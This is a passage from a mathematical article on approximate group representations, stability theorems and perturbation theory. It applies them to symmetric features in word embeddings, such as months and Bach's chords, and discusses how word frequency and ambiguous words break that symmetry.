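Switching to the averaged norm creates a new difficulty, because matrices can nearly compose and still be far from every exact representation of the same size. If a group's smallest irrep, apart from the constant one, has 1,001 dimensions, deleting the last row and column of each of that irrep's matrices leaves 1,000-by-1,000 matrices that still nearly compose, since one missing direction in a thousand hardly affects an average. But the only exact representation of that size leaves every vector where it is. In *On uniform Hilbert Schmidt stability of groups*, Akhtiamov and Dogon (2020) calculated that after a small correction to make the matrices unitary, the error is at most 0.13, yet no exact representation of the same size comes within one half.

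The natural candidate is the original representation, which has one dimension too many. Gowers and Hatami's theorem allows for this. De Chiffre, Ozawa and Thom (2017), in *Operator algebraic approach to inverse and stability theorems for amenable groups*, restate it as follows. If a finite group has an approximate representation by *n*-by-*n* matrices with averaged error ε below 1/16, then there is an exact representation π of dimension *m*, with

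$$n\le m\le\frac{n}{1-4\varepsilon^2},\qquad \lVert F(g)-U^{\top}\pi(g)\,U\rVert_{\mathrm{hs}}<42\,\varepsilon$$

for every element *g*, where *U* places the *n* dimensions inside the *m*. (With complex matrices, the transpose also conjugates.) Even at the largest permitted error, a space of fewer than 63 dimensions gains none. De Chiffre and colleagues extended the result to all amenable groups and to every norm that rotations leave unchanged. In their version, for each shift the error only has to be small on average over the shifts that one combines with it.

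Akhtiamov and Dogon proved that, in the averaged norm, commutative groups such as the month shifts never need the extra dimensions. They proved the same for groups with a commutative subgroup of bounded index, such as the symmetries of the 24 chords, where half of the symmetries are shifts. Their constant for commutative groups is about 400.

Here is how the theorems fare with the 31-degree rotation:

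| Result | Norm | Error allowed | Guaranteed distance | For ε = 0.209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazhdan, in the version of Burger and colleagues | operator | below 1/10 | ε + 120ε² | does not apply |
| Grove, Karcher and Ruh | averaged | up to π/(6√*n*) | 1.36ε | 0.284 |
| Gowers and Hatami | averaged | below 1/16 | 42ε | does not apply |
| De Chiffre and colleagues | any that rotations leave unchanged | any | 71ε | 14.8 |

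Two unitary matrices are never more than 2 apart, so the last figure is useless, and a constant of 42 gives no information until ε falls below 0.048. For small concept families, the general theorems are better as a reason to expect an exact representation than as an estimate of its distance. Running the averaging procedure and measuring the distance is more useful.

Gowers and Hatami's own proof uses Fourier analysis, and a simpler construction shows why that is natural. *The Grothendieck Game and Self-Testing Continuous Groups* (2026), a paper on checking that quantum devices work as claimed, sets it out in a few lines. Replace each vector *v* by the list *F*(0)*v*, *F*(1)*v*, …, *F*(11)*v*, divided by √12 to keep its length the same. Call this map *V*. Moving the list along by *k* places, with the front entries wrapping round to the back, is an operation *R*(*k*), and these operations form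 an exact representation however badly *F* behaves. Entry *j* of the list for *F*(*k*)*v* is *F*(*j*)*F*(*k*)*v*, whereas entry *j* of the moved list is *F*(*j* + *k*)*v*. Hence

$$\lVert VF(k)-R(k)V\rVert_{\mathrm{hs}}^2=\frac1{12}\sum_{j}\lVert F(j)F(k)-F(j+k)\rVert_{\mathrm{hs}}^2$$

where both sides average over the dimensions of *v*. The distance from an exact representation on the larger space is exactly the average composition error, with no constant and no condition on ε.

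The drawback is that the plane has become a space of 24 dimensions. A Fourier transform splits that space into irreps and shows how much of the lists lies in each. For the 31-degree rotation, more than 99.6 per cent of their squared length has wavenumber 1. Dropping the other wavenumbers leaves a plane that turns by 30 degrees a month. The limit on dimension makes Gowers and Hatami's theorem informative, because the identity above holds even for twelve random rotations.

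### The clock and the shift

Stability can fail with only two matrices. The *shift* matrix *S* moves *n* coordinates round by one place, like the 12-by-12 shuffle of the months. The *clock* matrix Ω leaves them in place but multiplies them by complex numbers of length 1, at angles of 0, 360/*n*, 720/*n* degrees and so on. The order in which one applies the two hardly matters:

$$S\Omega=\zeta\,\Omega S$$

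where ζ is the number of length 1 at an angle of 360/*n* degrees. For *n* = 100, the norm of *S*Ω − Ω*S* is 0.063, and it shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. One would expect a slight adjustment to make them commute. In 1983 Dan Voiculescu proved that it does not: in operator norm, the pairs stay a fixed distance away from all unitary pairs that commute. Exel and Loring later extended this to commuting matrices of any kind, according to *A Projection Characterization and Symmetry Bootstrap* (2024).

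The obstacle is a whole number that Lubotzky and Salomon (2026), in *$\mathbb{Z}^2$ is flexibly stable in the operator norm*, define for any two unitary matrices that nearly commute. Along the straight line from one product, *S*Ω, to the other, Ω*S*, the determinant traces a curve in the complex plane. The curve is closed because both products have the same determinant, and it never touches zero, so one can count how many times it goes round zero. For a commuting pair, the two products are equal and the count is 0. For the clock and shift, the matrices along the line are Ω*S* times a number that moves from ζ to 1. The determinant contains the *n*th power of that number, so its angle changes by *n* times 360/*n* degrees, which is one full turn. A small adjustment of the matrices moves the curve only slightly and cannot change the count.

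This count is the only obstruction. *On almost commuting unitary matrices* (Dor-On, Hall and Kachkovskiy, 2025) shows that when the count is 0, a commuting pair lies within a constant times the 2/15 power of the commutator's norm. Lubotzky and Salomon found that a few extra dimensions also remove the obstruction. They attach smaller clock-and-shift blocks that wind the opposite way, which brings the total to 0. These blocks can be a vanishing fraction of the original size. The clock-and-shift example is no longer a counterexample in the averaged norm. *Almost commuting matrices with respect to normalized Hilbert-Schmidt norm* (2010) proves that commuting unitaries always lie within 30 times the ninth root of the commutator's norm, although this bound falls below 2 only for commutators smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

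This example is consistent with Kazhdan's theorem, which requires an approximate representation to respect all products with one small error. Two commuting operations that can be repeated indefinitely generate the group of pairs of integers, which is amenable. The natural approximate representation sends the pair (*a*, *b*) to *SᵃΩᵇ*. The matrices nearly satisfy the relation that defines the group, *S*Ω = Ω*S*, but the error can grow large in longer products. Composing these matrices means moving a power of Ω past a power of *S*, and each exchange of a single Ω with a single *S* contributes another factor of ζ. For *n* = 100, moving Ω⁵ past *S*¹⁰ takes fifty exchanges, which together change the sign of the result and give an error of 2.

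The problem in this example mostly doesn't arise for small concept families. According to *Almost commuting unitaries with spectral gap are near commuting unitaries* (2008), nearly commuting unitaries lie near a commuting pair if each has a gap in its eigenvalues around the unit circle. The gaps between the clock's eigenvalues shrink as *n* grows. The eigenvalues of an approximate month shift cluster near multiples of 30 degrees, and those of a weekday shift near multiples of 51.4 degrees, so both have wide gaps. If the two shifts are close enough to commuting, they lie near a commuting pair.

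### Testing every pair of shifts

An analyst who fits only the "next month" matrix and checks one step at a time can miss a large error. With the 31-degree rotation, *F*(1)*F*(*k*) equals *F*(*k* + 1) for eleven of the twelve values of *k*. For the eleven-month shift, however, eleven of the twelve products are wrong. Errors accumulate more over longer cycles. An excess of half a degree per day is a matrix error of only 0.009, but it adds up to half a turn over 365 dates.

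If *F*(*k*) is defined as the *k*th power of *F*(1), every composition error is either zero or the error after twelve steps, so the only thing left to test is whether twelve steps return to the starting month. Fitting the twelve shifts separately is a stronger test, because *F*(2) can then differ from *F*(1) applied twice. The fit should use length-preserving matrices in the few dimensions where the family varies. The analyst can then compute all 144 errors, report the largest and the average, and use the averaging procedure to find the exact representation and its distance from the fitted matrices.

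A second error to report is the distance between where the fitted matrices send the words and where the words they should match actually are. Rotations by multiples of 51.4 degrees compose perfectly, but because the weekdays in Llama are unevenly spaced, none of them carries every weekday exactly onto the next. A small ε therefore means that the *matrices* are nearly symmetric, but they can still fit the data poorly.

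### An exact representation and a remainder

For a finite group, allowing approximate representations introduces no new kinds of structure. Once the error is small enough, every *F*(*k*) is the matrix of an exact representation plus a remainder whose size is limited by the error. The exact representation is still built from the group's irreps. A plane that turns 45 degrees a month is not one of these irreps, and it does not qualify as an approximate representation either, because twelve such steps make a turn and a half, which gives a composition error of 2, the largest possible.

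The analyst also cannot choose freely from the list. For example, rotations of 30*k* and 60*k* degrees are opposite at *k* = 6, where they equal 180 and 360 degrees, so no set of matrices can be less than 1 away from both. Gowers and Hatami prove more generally that two irreps of the same dimension that stay less than 1 apart are the same up to a change of axes.

The hypothesis can also be refuted. Burger and colleagues note that the composition error is never more than three times the distance to the nearest exact representation, so a measured error of 0.6 rules out any exact representation closer than 0.2. Someone who sets a tolerance of 0.2 before looking at the model has therefore made a claim that can be refuted with twelve fitted matrices, whereas a tolerance of 2 is too loose to exclude anything.

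A similar result holds for permutations of words. Suppose we ask a model which month comes *k* months after each of the twelve, and its answers for every *k* are a reordering of the months. These reorderings form an *approximate action* if they nearly compose, and the natural measure of error is the share of months that end up in the wrong place. Akhtiamov and Dogon report that Becker and Chapman proved a counterpart of the theorem of De Chiffre and colleagues for permutations, again allowing a small increase in size, in this case a few extra points. Without the extra points, even the integers are not stable under permutations, although they are stable under matrices in the averaged norm. Stability is hardly in question for twelve months, because two different reorderings disagree about at least two months, so an error below one sixth must be zero.

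The theorems limit the size of the remainder but not its pattern. In the 31-degree example, the remainder grows steadily with the length of the shift. A single badly fitted shift could produce an equally large remainder, and the theorems would apply in the same way to both.

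## Predicting how a small break in symmetry changes the features

Two remainders of the same size can affect the features differently. One might stretch the months' circle into an ellipse, while the other leaves it round and pushes individual months out of place. The mathematics for distinguishing these effects dates from the 1920s, when physicists used it to calculate how a weak electric or magnetic field splits an atom's energy levels.

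We can write the table as M* = M₀ + *E*, where M₀ is the invariant part and the perturbation *E* is the rest. M₀ contains the average of each set of entries that symmetry would make equal, so the entries of *E* add up to zero over each set. Unequal word frequencies are one source of *E*, but for now only the pattern of *E* matters.

### Splitting a pair of equal eigenvalues

In M₀, all waves with wavenumber *k* have the same eigenvalue λ*ₖ*, wherever their crests fall. For *k* from 1 to 5, scale such a wave to length 1 and let an angle φ set the position of its crests:

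$$u(m)=\frac{\cos(30km^\circ-\varphi)}{\sqrt6}$$

With *E* present, *u*ᵀ*Mu* equals λ*ₖ* + *u*ᵀ*Eu*, which depends on φ. If *E* is small compared with the distance from λ*ₖ* to the other eigenvalues, the largest and smallest values of this expression over φ are, to first order, the two new eigenvalues. Physicists call this method degenerate perturbation theory, where "degenerate" means that the original eigenvalues coincide.

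The calculation is shortest when *E* is diagonal, so that it changes only each month's entry with itself. Call these changes *e*₀ to *e*₁₁. Since cos²*x* is (1 + cos 2*x*)/2,

$$u^\top E u=\frac16\sum_m e_m\cos^2(30km^\circ-\varphi)=\frac1{12}\sum_m e_m+\frac1{12}\sum_m e_m\cos(60km^\circ-2\varphi)$$

The first sum on the right is zero. The second compares the changes with a wave of wavenumber 2*k*, and as φ varies it moves between plus and minus the size of a single Fourier coefficient:

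$$\lambda_k\ \longrightarrow\ \lambda_k\pm|\hat e_{2k}|,\qquad \hat e_q=\frac1{12}\sum_m e_m\,e^{-i\,30qm^\circ}$$

The pair therefore splits by twice the size of *E*'s coefficient at wavenumber 2*k*. No other component of *E* contributes to the split at this order, because squaring a wave doubles its wavenumber. Physicists call this kind of result a selection rule.

For example, suppose the self-entries are higher for winter months than for summer months, following a one-year wave of amplitude *A*. This splits no pair at first order, because 2*k* is never odd, but it mixes patterns whose wavenumbers differ by one. The once-a-year pattern gains a component of wavenumber 2 with relative length *A*/(2(λ₁ − λ₂)). With *A* = 0.3 and the spacing of about 1.06 between the first two pairs in text8, that length is 0.14, which lowers the purity to 0.98. Eigenvalue splitting and purity depend on different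 parts of *E*, so an analyst should report both.

With only twelve months, waves of wavenumber 8 and 10 take the same values as waves of wavenumber 4 and 2 respectively, apart from direction. A diagonal break of wavenumber 2 must therefore split the first and fifth pairs equally and leave the other three alone. A similar rule applies off the diagonal. Among the entries for months a fixed distance apart, such as three months, only the part that varies 2*k* times round the year can split pair *k*. These entries can split the first and fifth pairs unequally, because those at odd separations contribute to the two pairs with opposite signs. Unequal splitting is evidence that the break is not confined to the diagonal, if it is more than noise or a higher-order effect.

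### The ellipse of the months

An embedding multiplies each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the ratio of the ellipse's axes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k+|\hat e_{2k}|}{\lambda_k-|\hat e_{2k}|}}$$

The text8 eigenvalues of Storan and colleagues are 2.17 and 1.59 in the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 in the second. With these eigenvalues, the ratios are the 1.17 and 1.08 given earlier. If *E* were diagonal, its coefficients at wavenumbers 2 and 4 would be half the difference within each pair, 0.29 and 0.06.

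A single unusual month cannot explain these numbers. Raising July's self-entry by 0.6 would split every pair by 0.1, because it would raise the value for the wave that peaks at July but not for the wave that is zero there. The first circle would become about 3 per cent longer along the line from January to July. To split the first pair by the observed 0.58, July's entry would have to rise by 3.5, but entries of M* can only range from −2 to 2. That change would also split the second pair by 0.58, when the observed split is only 0.12. Several entries must be off together, in a pattern that is much stronger at wavenumber 2 than at wavenumber 4.

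None of this tests the theory yet, because Storan and colleagues computed their month vectors from M*, and the ellipse follows from the table by algebra. A test would use word counts to predict the shape that the month vectors form in a separately trained model. The counts determine the direction of the ellipse as well as its length. For a diagonal break, the long axis passes through the months where the wavenumber-2 part of *E* is highest, so it should pass through the same months in models trained from different random seeds.

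Language models complicate such a test because they can use context. When Karkada and colleagues prompted a model with the bare word "May", its vector stayed out of place in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded through the layers. So a break in the raw counts may not appear in the activations.

### How far the plane can tilt

*E* can also tilt a pair's plane towards other patterns, which is why the purities fall below 1. Davis and Kahan published the standard limit on this tilt in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs a gap only between the unperturbed eigenvalues. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it for the space that the leading *d* eigenvectors span:

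$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{2\,\lVert E\rVert}{\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1}}$$

Here Θ is the largest angle between the old space and the new one, the norm is the operator norm, and the eigenvalues are those of M₀ in decreasing order. The larger the eigenvalue gap, the less a perturbation of a given size can rotate the space.

The theorem concerns whole spaces because, as *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains, repeated eigenvalues cause trouble for statements about single eigenvectors. When two eigenvalues are equal, the gap between them is zero, so even a tiny *E* can set the long axis in any direction in the plane. An embedding that keeps the whole plane is barely affected, since a tiny *E* hardly stretches the circle. But if the embedding has room for only one of the two directions, a barely measurable bias in the data can determine which direction it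 keeps, which would otherwise depend on the random initialization.

For the months, the bound is correct but loose. No eigenvalue can move by more than the norm of *E*, and 2.17 and 1.59 started from the same value, so the norm is at least half their difference, or 0.29. If we take the averages of the two measured pairs, 1.88 and 0.82, as the unperturbed eigenvalues, the gap is 1.06, and the theorem's bound on the tilt is at least 33 degrees. We can calculate the actual tilt from the purities. The second eigenvector has 14 per cent of its squared length outside the wavenumber-1 plane and the first has 1 per cent, so the largest angle is 22 or 23 degrees.

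### Deleting the months' own counts

The bound is more useful for explaining why, in the experiment described earlier, the circle survived when Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries of M* to zero. (They left "May" out when finding the principal components.) The dot products between the month vectors even came close to the original month–month entries, although the embedding was computed without them. Without the bound, this result would seem to refute the claim that the circle comes from the symmetry of the months' part of M*, since destroying that part should then destroy the circle.

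Their explanation is a *latent variable*, a quantity that influences the words without appearing in the text itself. In this case it is the time of year, *t*. Each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time *tᵢ*, and its probability rises and falls around that time:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

The function *g* has one peak, averages zero over the year and is the same for every word. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

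$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\big)$$

where K̃ is the average over the year of the product of the two words' seasonal variations. It depends only on how far apart their favourite times are. When *N* words have evenly spaced favourite times, the table for all of them is circulant, with the months as twelve rows among *N*. Its leading eigenvalues and the gaps between the pairs grow in proportion to *N*. The deletion changes only 144 entries, however large *N* is.

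If *g* is a weak cosine wave of height *a*, for example, the leading pair has eigenvalue *Na*²/4 and the other eigenvalues are close to zero. The deleted block has norm 12*a*²/4, so the Davis–Kahan bound on the sine of the plane's tilt is 24/*N*, whatever the value of *a*. With a thousand seasonal words, the plane tilts by at most 1.4 degrees. With only the months and ten other words, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. An exact calculation for this case shows that if the ten words are evenly spread over the year, the months still form a perfect circle in the two leading dimensions, with 64 per cent of its former radius.

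Real words differ in more than season, so Karkada and colleagues extended the model by giving each word several yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, that affect which words appear near it, independently of the season. The seasonal patterns stay separate from the attribute patterns, and the circle remains. However, many real attributes will violate this assumption of independence.

They also tested the explanation by varying the number of helper words. To find seasonal words, they measured how strongly each word in the vocabulary aligned with each month's vector, then combined the twelve values into an arrow whose direction gives a time of year and whose length gives how seasonal the word is. When they drew helpers from the hundred most seasonal words, the error in the reconstructed circle fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helpers. Random words also reduced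 the error, but more slowly. The choice of seasonal helpers is somewhat circular, since they used the month vectors to select them. The experiments with random words and the full vocabulary do not have this problem.

Deleting all the month–month entries is also a weaker test than it seems, because it leaves that block symmetric. A block of zeros depends only on separation, as the symmetry requires, so the deletion removes whatever asymmetry the entries had along with their information. The experiment shows that the embedding doesn't need those entries, but not that it would withstand an uneven change to them. Deleting only the entries among the winter months would be a harder test.

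Even so, the result weakens the case for explaining the circle by the symmetry of twelve words. In the latent-variable model, that symmetry follows from the assumptions that the year has no special starting point and that every word has the same seasonal profile. The months get their symmetry from the year, as do "ski" and "beach". The latent-variable explanation also makes two predictions that don't follow from the symmetry of twelve words. "Ski" should lie on the winter side of the months' own plane, and a family with few companion words should lose its shape when its internal counts disappear.

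Bach's chords would be a good family for the second test. Storan and colleagues' vocabulary has only 92 chord types, and the 24 major and minor triads make up 78 per cent of the chords in the music. Deleting the counts of how often triads occur with one another should therefore do much more damage than deleting those counts for the months did.

Because of the latent variable, an analyst should also look for *E* in biases that hundreds of seasonal words share. Such a bias grows with *N*, as the gap does, so it will show in a low-dimensional embedding of a large vocabulary, while an irregularity confined to the month–month entries will hardly show. For example, in the cosine model with the month–month entries deleted, crowding the other seasonal words into midwinter and midsummer would turn the months' circle into an ellipse.

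### Assigning the break to an irrep

Calling a symmetry "broken" predicts nothing until one says which irrep *E* belongs to. Particle physics has a famous example.

By the early 1960s, physicists knew of many particles related to the proton and neutron, and they used a group called SU(3) to sort them into sets that match its irreps. If the symmetry were exact, every particle in a set would have the same mass. In the set of eight that contains the proton and neutron, the masses range from about 939 MeV for those two (MeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) to about 1,318 MeV for the Ξ particles. The Ξ particles are 40 per cent heavier, so the symmetry break is not small.

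Murray Gell-Mann in 1961 and Susumu Okubo in 1962 assumed that the breaking term belongs to the group's eight-dimensional irrep, and they worked out its effect to first order. The set of eight contains four distinct masses, if one ignores differences of a few MeV. Under their assumption three adjustable numbers determine all four, which leaves one relation that the masses must satisfy:

$$\frac{m_N+m_\Xi}{2}=\frac{3m_\Lambda+m_\Sigma}{4}$$

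With the measured masses, the left side is 1,129 MeV and the right side is 1,135.

For a set of ten particles, the same assumption leaves only two adjustable numbers, and the set's four masses must be equally spaced. Three of the masses were known, at about 1,232, 1,385 and 1,533 MeV, which are 153 and 148 MeV apart. Another step of that size gives a mass of about 1,680 MeV for the missing tenth particle. Experimenters found this particle, the omega-minus, in 1964, and its mass is 1,672 MeV.

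These predictions depended on Gell-Mann and Okubo leaving out breaking terms from larger irreps. If they had also included a term from the 27-dimensional irrep, the set of eight would have had four adjustable numbers for its four masses, so the theory would no longer have implied a relation between them. The set of ten would have had three adjustable numbers. The known masses would have fixed all three and still put the omega-minus at about 1,676 MeV, but their equal spacing would no longer have tested the theory. Adding a term from the 64-dimensional irrep would have given the set of ten a fourth adjustable number, and the formula would then have fitted any mass for the tenth particle.

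The same kind of count works for the months. An unrestricted *E* has 71 free numbers, not counting the seven in the kernel. If *E* contains only wavenumber 2, it has 14 numbers, two for each of the seven separations, and the other 57 combinations must be zero. If it is also diagonal, only two numbers remain, a height and a direction. In text8 the second pair splits by 0.12, which a break of pure wavenumber 2 does not explain at first order. Anyone proposing such a break would have to show that sampling noise could produce a split that large, or else add a wavenumber-4 term, which would make the description longer.

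### Weights that can break any symmetry

Equivariant networks, a popular tool in machine learning, drop this restriction. A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output. Group convolution guarantees this by making the weight between positions *g* and *h* depend only on *g*⁻¹*h*, the same condition that an invariant M* satisfies. But the systems people want to model are seldom exactly symmetric. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2022) defines a function's equivariance error as the largest difference between transforming its input and transforming its output, and proves that a strictly equivariant network must differ from the function by at least half that error on some input.

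Their remedy, *relaxed group convolution*, combines *L* kernels with weights that can vary from place to place:

$$\Psi(g,h)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l(h)\,\Psi_l(g^{-1}h)$$

If every *w* is constant, the layer is exactly equivariant. The relaxed networks forecast simulated smoke and real jet flow better than both strictly symmetric networks and networks with no built-in symmetry. Three kernels usually worked best.

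The simplest layer, with one input and one output for each month, shows how much freedom this allows. It has 144 weights, which exact symmetry reduces to 12 free numbers. If the weights are rearranged so that each row belongs to one input month and each column to one separation, the formula makes the new table a sum of *L* products of a column vector and a row vector. The table can therefore be any matrix of rank *L* or less. Such matrices have *L*(24 − *L*) free numbers, which is 23 for one kernel, 63 for three and all 144 for twelve. With a smaller group, fewer kernels are enough to remove most of the constraints. For the four quarter turns of a square, three kernels already give 15 free numbers for 16 weights.

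Even with one kernel, a relaxed group convolution allows every kind of symmetry breaking. Wang, Hofgard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* that the weights *w*(*h*) transform as the regular representation, which has one coordinate per group element, permutes these coordinates, and contains every irrep. This is like adding every possible breaking term to Gell-Mann and Okubo's analysis at once, so a good fit cannot confirm any particular break.

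Relaxed networks have some protection against using this freedom needlessly. The 2022 design can penalise differences between the weights, although its inventors say the penalty's strength does not directly control how equivariant the network becomes. The 2024 paper starts with all the weights equal and proves that training makes them differ only if the input and output together have less symmetry than the network.

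It illustrates this with three tasks for a network built around quarter turns. When the network was trained to map a square to a square, its four weights stayed equal. When the target was a rectangle, the weights for no turn and a half turn stayed equal to each other, as did those for the two quarter turns. When the target had no symmetry, all four weights differed. Projected onto the group's four irreps, the weights for the square have only the constant component, those for the rectangle also have the component that changes sign at each quarter turn, and those for the target with no symmetry have all four.

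This projection identifies the break after training, which is useful for exploring data but doesn't predict anything. To make a prediction, an analyst can fix the allowed irreps before fitting. For the months, restricting a single list of twelve weights to the constant and wavenumber 2 leaves three free numbers instead of twelve. The analyst can then test the prediction by fitting an unrestricted list to text that wasn't used to choose the irreps. A large component at wavenumber 3 would show that the proposed break was wrong.

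## Correcting for unequal word frequencies

Before assigning a break to an irrep, an analyst should rule out unequal word frequencies as a simpler cause. Some months appear more than others in a model's training data, but this often does not break the symmetry among the twelve.

### Why frequency cancels in M*

Take the condition that Karkada and colleagues place on the data: two months a distance *d* apart occur together C̃(*d*) times as often as chance would predict. In symbols, P with two subscripts equals *PᵢPⱼ*C̃(*d*). Substituting this into M* gives

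$$M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_iP_j\tilde C(d)-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\big(P_iP_j\tilde C(d)+P_iP_j\big)}=\frac{2\,(\tilde C(d)-1)}{\tilde C(d)+1}$$

The table no longer depends on how common each word is. If July became ten times as common and the new mentions appeared with the same words in the same proportions as the old ones, July's row would not change. The latent-variable model of the seasons has the same property, since it lets each word have its own overall frequency.

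In text8, after the correction for "may" described below, the month counts range from 2,771 to 3,650. That spread alone cannot explain why the eigenvalues in the first pair are unequal. Randomly deleting mentions of the more common months until all twelve are equally frequent would not help, because it leaves M* unchanged on average and only makes the counts noisier.

The cancellation holds in the table, but not necessarily in a model fitted to it. If a model is trained on common pairs more often and has too few dimensions to fit every pair, it may fit the common ones more closely.

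### Learners that fit raw covariance

Some learners never divide by frequency. The autoencoder without a ReLU that Prieto and colleagues trained keeps the leading principal components of the raw covariance, whose entry for two words is P*ᵢⱼ* − *PᵢPⱼ*. Write each month's frequency as *p*(1 + *eᵢ*), where the *eᵢ* average to zero. Then

$$P_{ij}-P_iP_j=p^2\,(1+e_i)(1+e_j)\,\big(\tilde C(d)-1\big)$$

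With equal frequencies this table would be circulant, with some eigenvalue κ*ₖ* for wavenumber *k*. The frequencies enter twice, once through the row and once through the column. For a wave *u* of length 1, the first-order change in the eigenvalue is therefore

$$2\kappa_k\sum_m e_m\,u(m)^2$$

As the crests of the wave move round the year, this sum varies between plus and minus |ê₂*ₖ*|, the Fourier coefficient of *e* at wavenumber 2*k*, by the same doubling of wavenumbers as for a diagonal break. So

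$$\kappa_k\ \longrightarrow\ \kappa_k\,\big(1\pm 2|\hat e_{2k}|\big)$$

and the pair splits by 4|ê₂*ₖ*| relative to its eigenvalue.

Suppose July is 20 per cent more frequent than the other months, which are all equally frequent. The coefficient is 0.2/12 at every wavenumber, and each of the five pairs splits by 4 × 0.2/12, or about 6.7 per cent. If the learner fits the whole table, the circle becomes about 3 per cent longer in July's direction.

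If a set of vectors reproduces the circulant table, multiplying each month's vector by 1 + *eᵢ* gives vectors that reproduce the uneven one. July's vector then keeps its direction but is 20 per cent longer. An analyst who suspects this distortion can divide each vector by the word's frequency before centring, or compare only the angles between the uncentred vectors. If unequal frequency was the only cause, the regular spacing will return.

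The size of the effect depends on what the learner fits. For features that are either on or off, each word's diagonal entry is *Pᵢ*(1 − *Pᵢ*), which grows roughly in proportion to frequency rather than to its square. When the words are rare, these diagonal entries dominate, and the factor of four falls towards two. Prieto and colleagues used correlations to display the cyclic pattern of the months in Wikipedia. Correlations remove only about half of the frequency effect, because they divide each covariance by the two words' standard deviations, which for rare words are close to the square roots of their frequencies.

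Even modest differences in word frequency can matter in a raw covariance. If each month in text8 had either the highest or the lowest of the actual month counts, arranged to split the first pair as much as possible, the split would be about 36 per cent. When a linear autoencoder has only one dimension available for a plane, a small frequency difference can also determine which line in that plane it keeps. What looks like spontaneous symmetry breaking may therefore be explicit breaking by frequency.

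### Common and rare words in an autoencoder

With a ReLU, unequal word frequencies can do more than stretch a circle. Leaving out a word that appears in a share *P* of the examples adds an expected squared error of *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.09 for a word in one example out of ten and about 0.01 for a word in one out of a hundred. Recovering common words accurately therefore reduces the training error more than recovering rare ones.

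Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in their width-800 network for 10,000 Wikipedia words. They tested whether a decoder without a ReLU could recover each word with an R² of at least 0.5. The 522 most frequent words passed, and another 4,073 reached the threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. More than half the vocabulary fell into neither group, presumably because the network did not recover most of those words well enough.

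The reconstruction of rarer words depends on the words around them. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on ordinary text, but close to zero when the input contained only the word itself. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. "Christmas" is common enough to be reconstructed slightly better on its own, with an output of 0.2 where the target is 1, but its reconstruction also depends on words such as "December".

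If the members of a family differ greatly in frequency, a common member could therefore have its own axis while the rare ones share a few directions. No first-order formula describes such a large break in symmetry, and dividing by frequency would not correct it.

The evidence that this happens within a single family is indirect. Prieto and colleagues suggest that frequency partly explains why the months reach right angles before the Roman numerals do. (One of their captions gives the opposite order, but their weight measurements show the months separating first.) However, the two groups also differ in how their members correlate. A cleaner test would use the artificial months, whose correlations the experimenter controls, and make only July more common.

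### When one spelling has two meanings

The cancellation in M* requires the extra mentions of a word to keep the same company as the others. The verb "may" does not. Let *s* be the share of its occurrences that refer to the month, and suppose that the verb appears near other months exactly as often as chance predicts. The ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence for "may" and another month is then

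$$1+s\,\big(\tilde C(d)-1\big)$$

instead of C̃(*d*). In text8, Storan and colleagues classified 3,129 of the 19,115 occurrences as the month, so *s* is about 0.16. If April and the month of May occur together five times as often as chance, the mixed word has a ratio of only 1.66, and its entry in M* falls from 1.33 to 0.49. May's whole row shrinks towards zero in this way, and its vector leaves the circle.

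Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence of "may" if it was followed by two digits, preceded by a digit, or next to another month. Text8 spells out numbers digit by digit. This filtering raised the average cosine between predicted and measured month vectors by 0.06. Over twelve months that adds up to 0.72, so one badly misplaced month could account for the whole increase.

The filter is slightly biased because its last condition selects occurrences of "may" that have another month nearby, which is also what the table measures. The other eleven months kept all their occurrences, including those with no number or month beside them. Applying the same filter to all twelve would show how much of the improvement comes from the selection. Leaving May out of the principal components, as Karkada and colleagues did, avoids the problem but removes one of the twelve points the theory is supposed to predict.

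When star names have other senses, those senses can completely hide a symmetry. Storan and colleagues measured the correlation between the entries of M* for pairs of celestial objects and the cosines of the angles between them in the sky. In text8 it was 0.01, no better than chance, because most uses of the relevant words there have nothing to do with the sky. In four stargazing guides it ranged from 0.22 to 0.45, although text8 is 130 times as long as the guides combined. They chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books by testing for this same correlation, at a threshold that about one book in twenty would pass by chance. Four is more than the one or so expected by chance, but the selection probably inflated the guides' correlations somewhat.

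Choosing suitable text can replace a filter, as long as the choice does not assume the answer. For month names, one could keep only passages that a separate classifier labels as dates.

### Noisy counts for rare words

Even when the true frequencies cancel, the measured ones need not. Let *R* be the number of times two words occur together, divided by the number expected by chance. Storan and colleagues point out that M* can be written as

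$$M^*=2\tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\ln R\big)$$

so for moderate values it is close to the logarithm of *R*. If co-occurrences happen independently, their number *W* follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is about √*W*. The relative error is therefore 1/√*W*, which is also the approximate error of ln *R*. (The errors in the two words' own counts are usually much smaller.)

Rarity hurts twice, because the expected number of meetings is proportional to the product of the two frequencies. For two words in a text as long as text8, counting pairs up to 16 words apart without extra weight for close ones, and assuming that they meet five times as often as chance:

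| Mentions of each word | Meetings expected by chance | Meetings at five times chance | Error of ln *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 17 | 85 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.85 | formula fails |

In the last row, the two words never occur together in about 43 per cent of samples, even though they are much more likely to occur together than chance would predict. In those samples, the entry of M* is −2, the lowest possible value.

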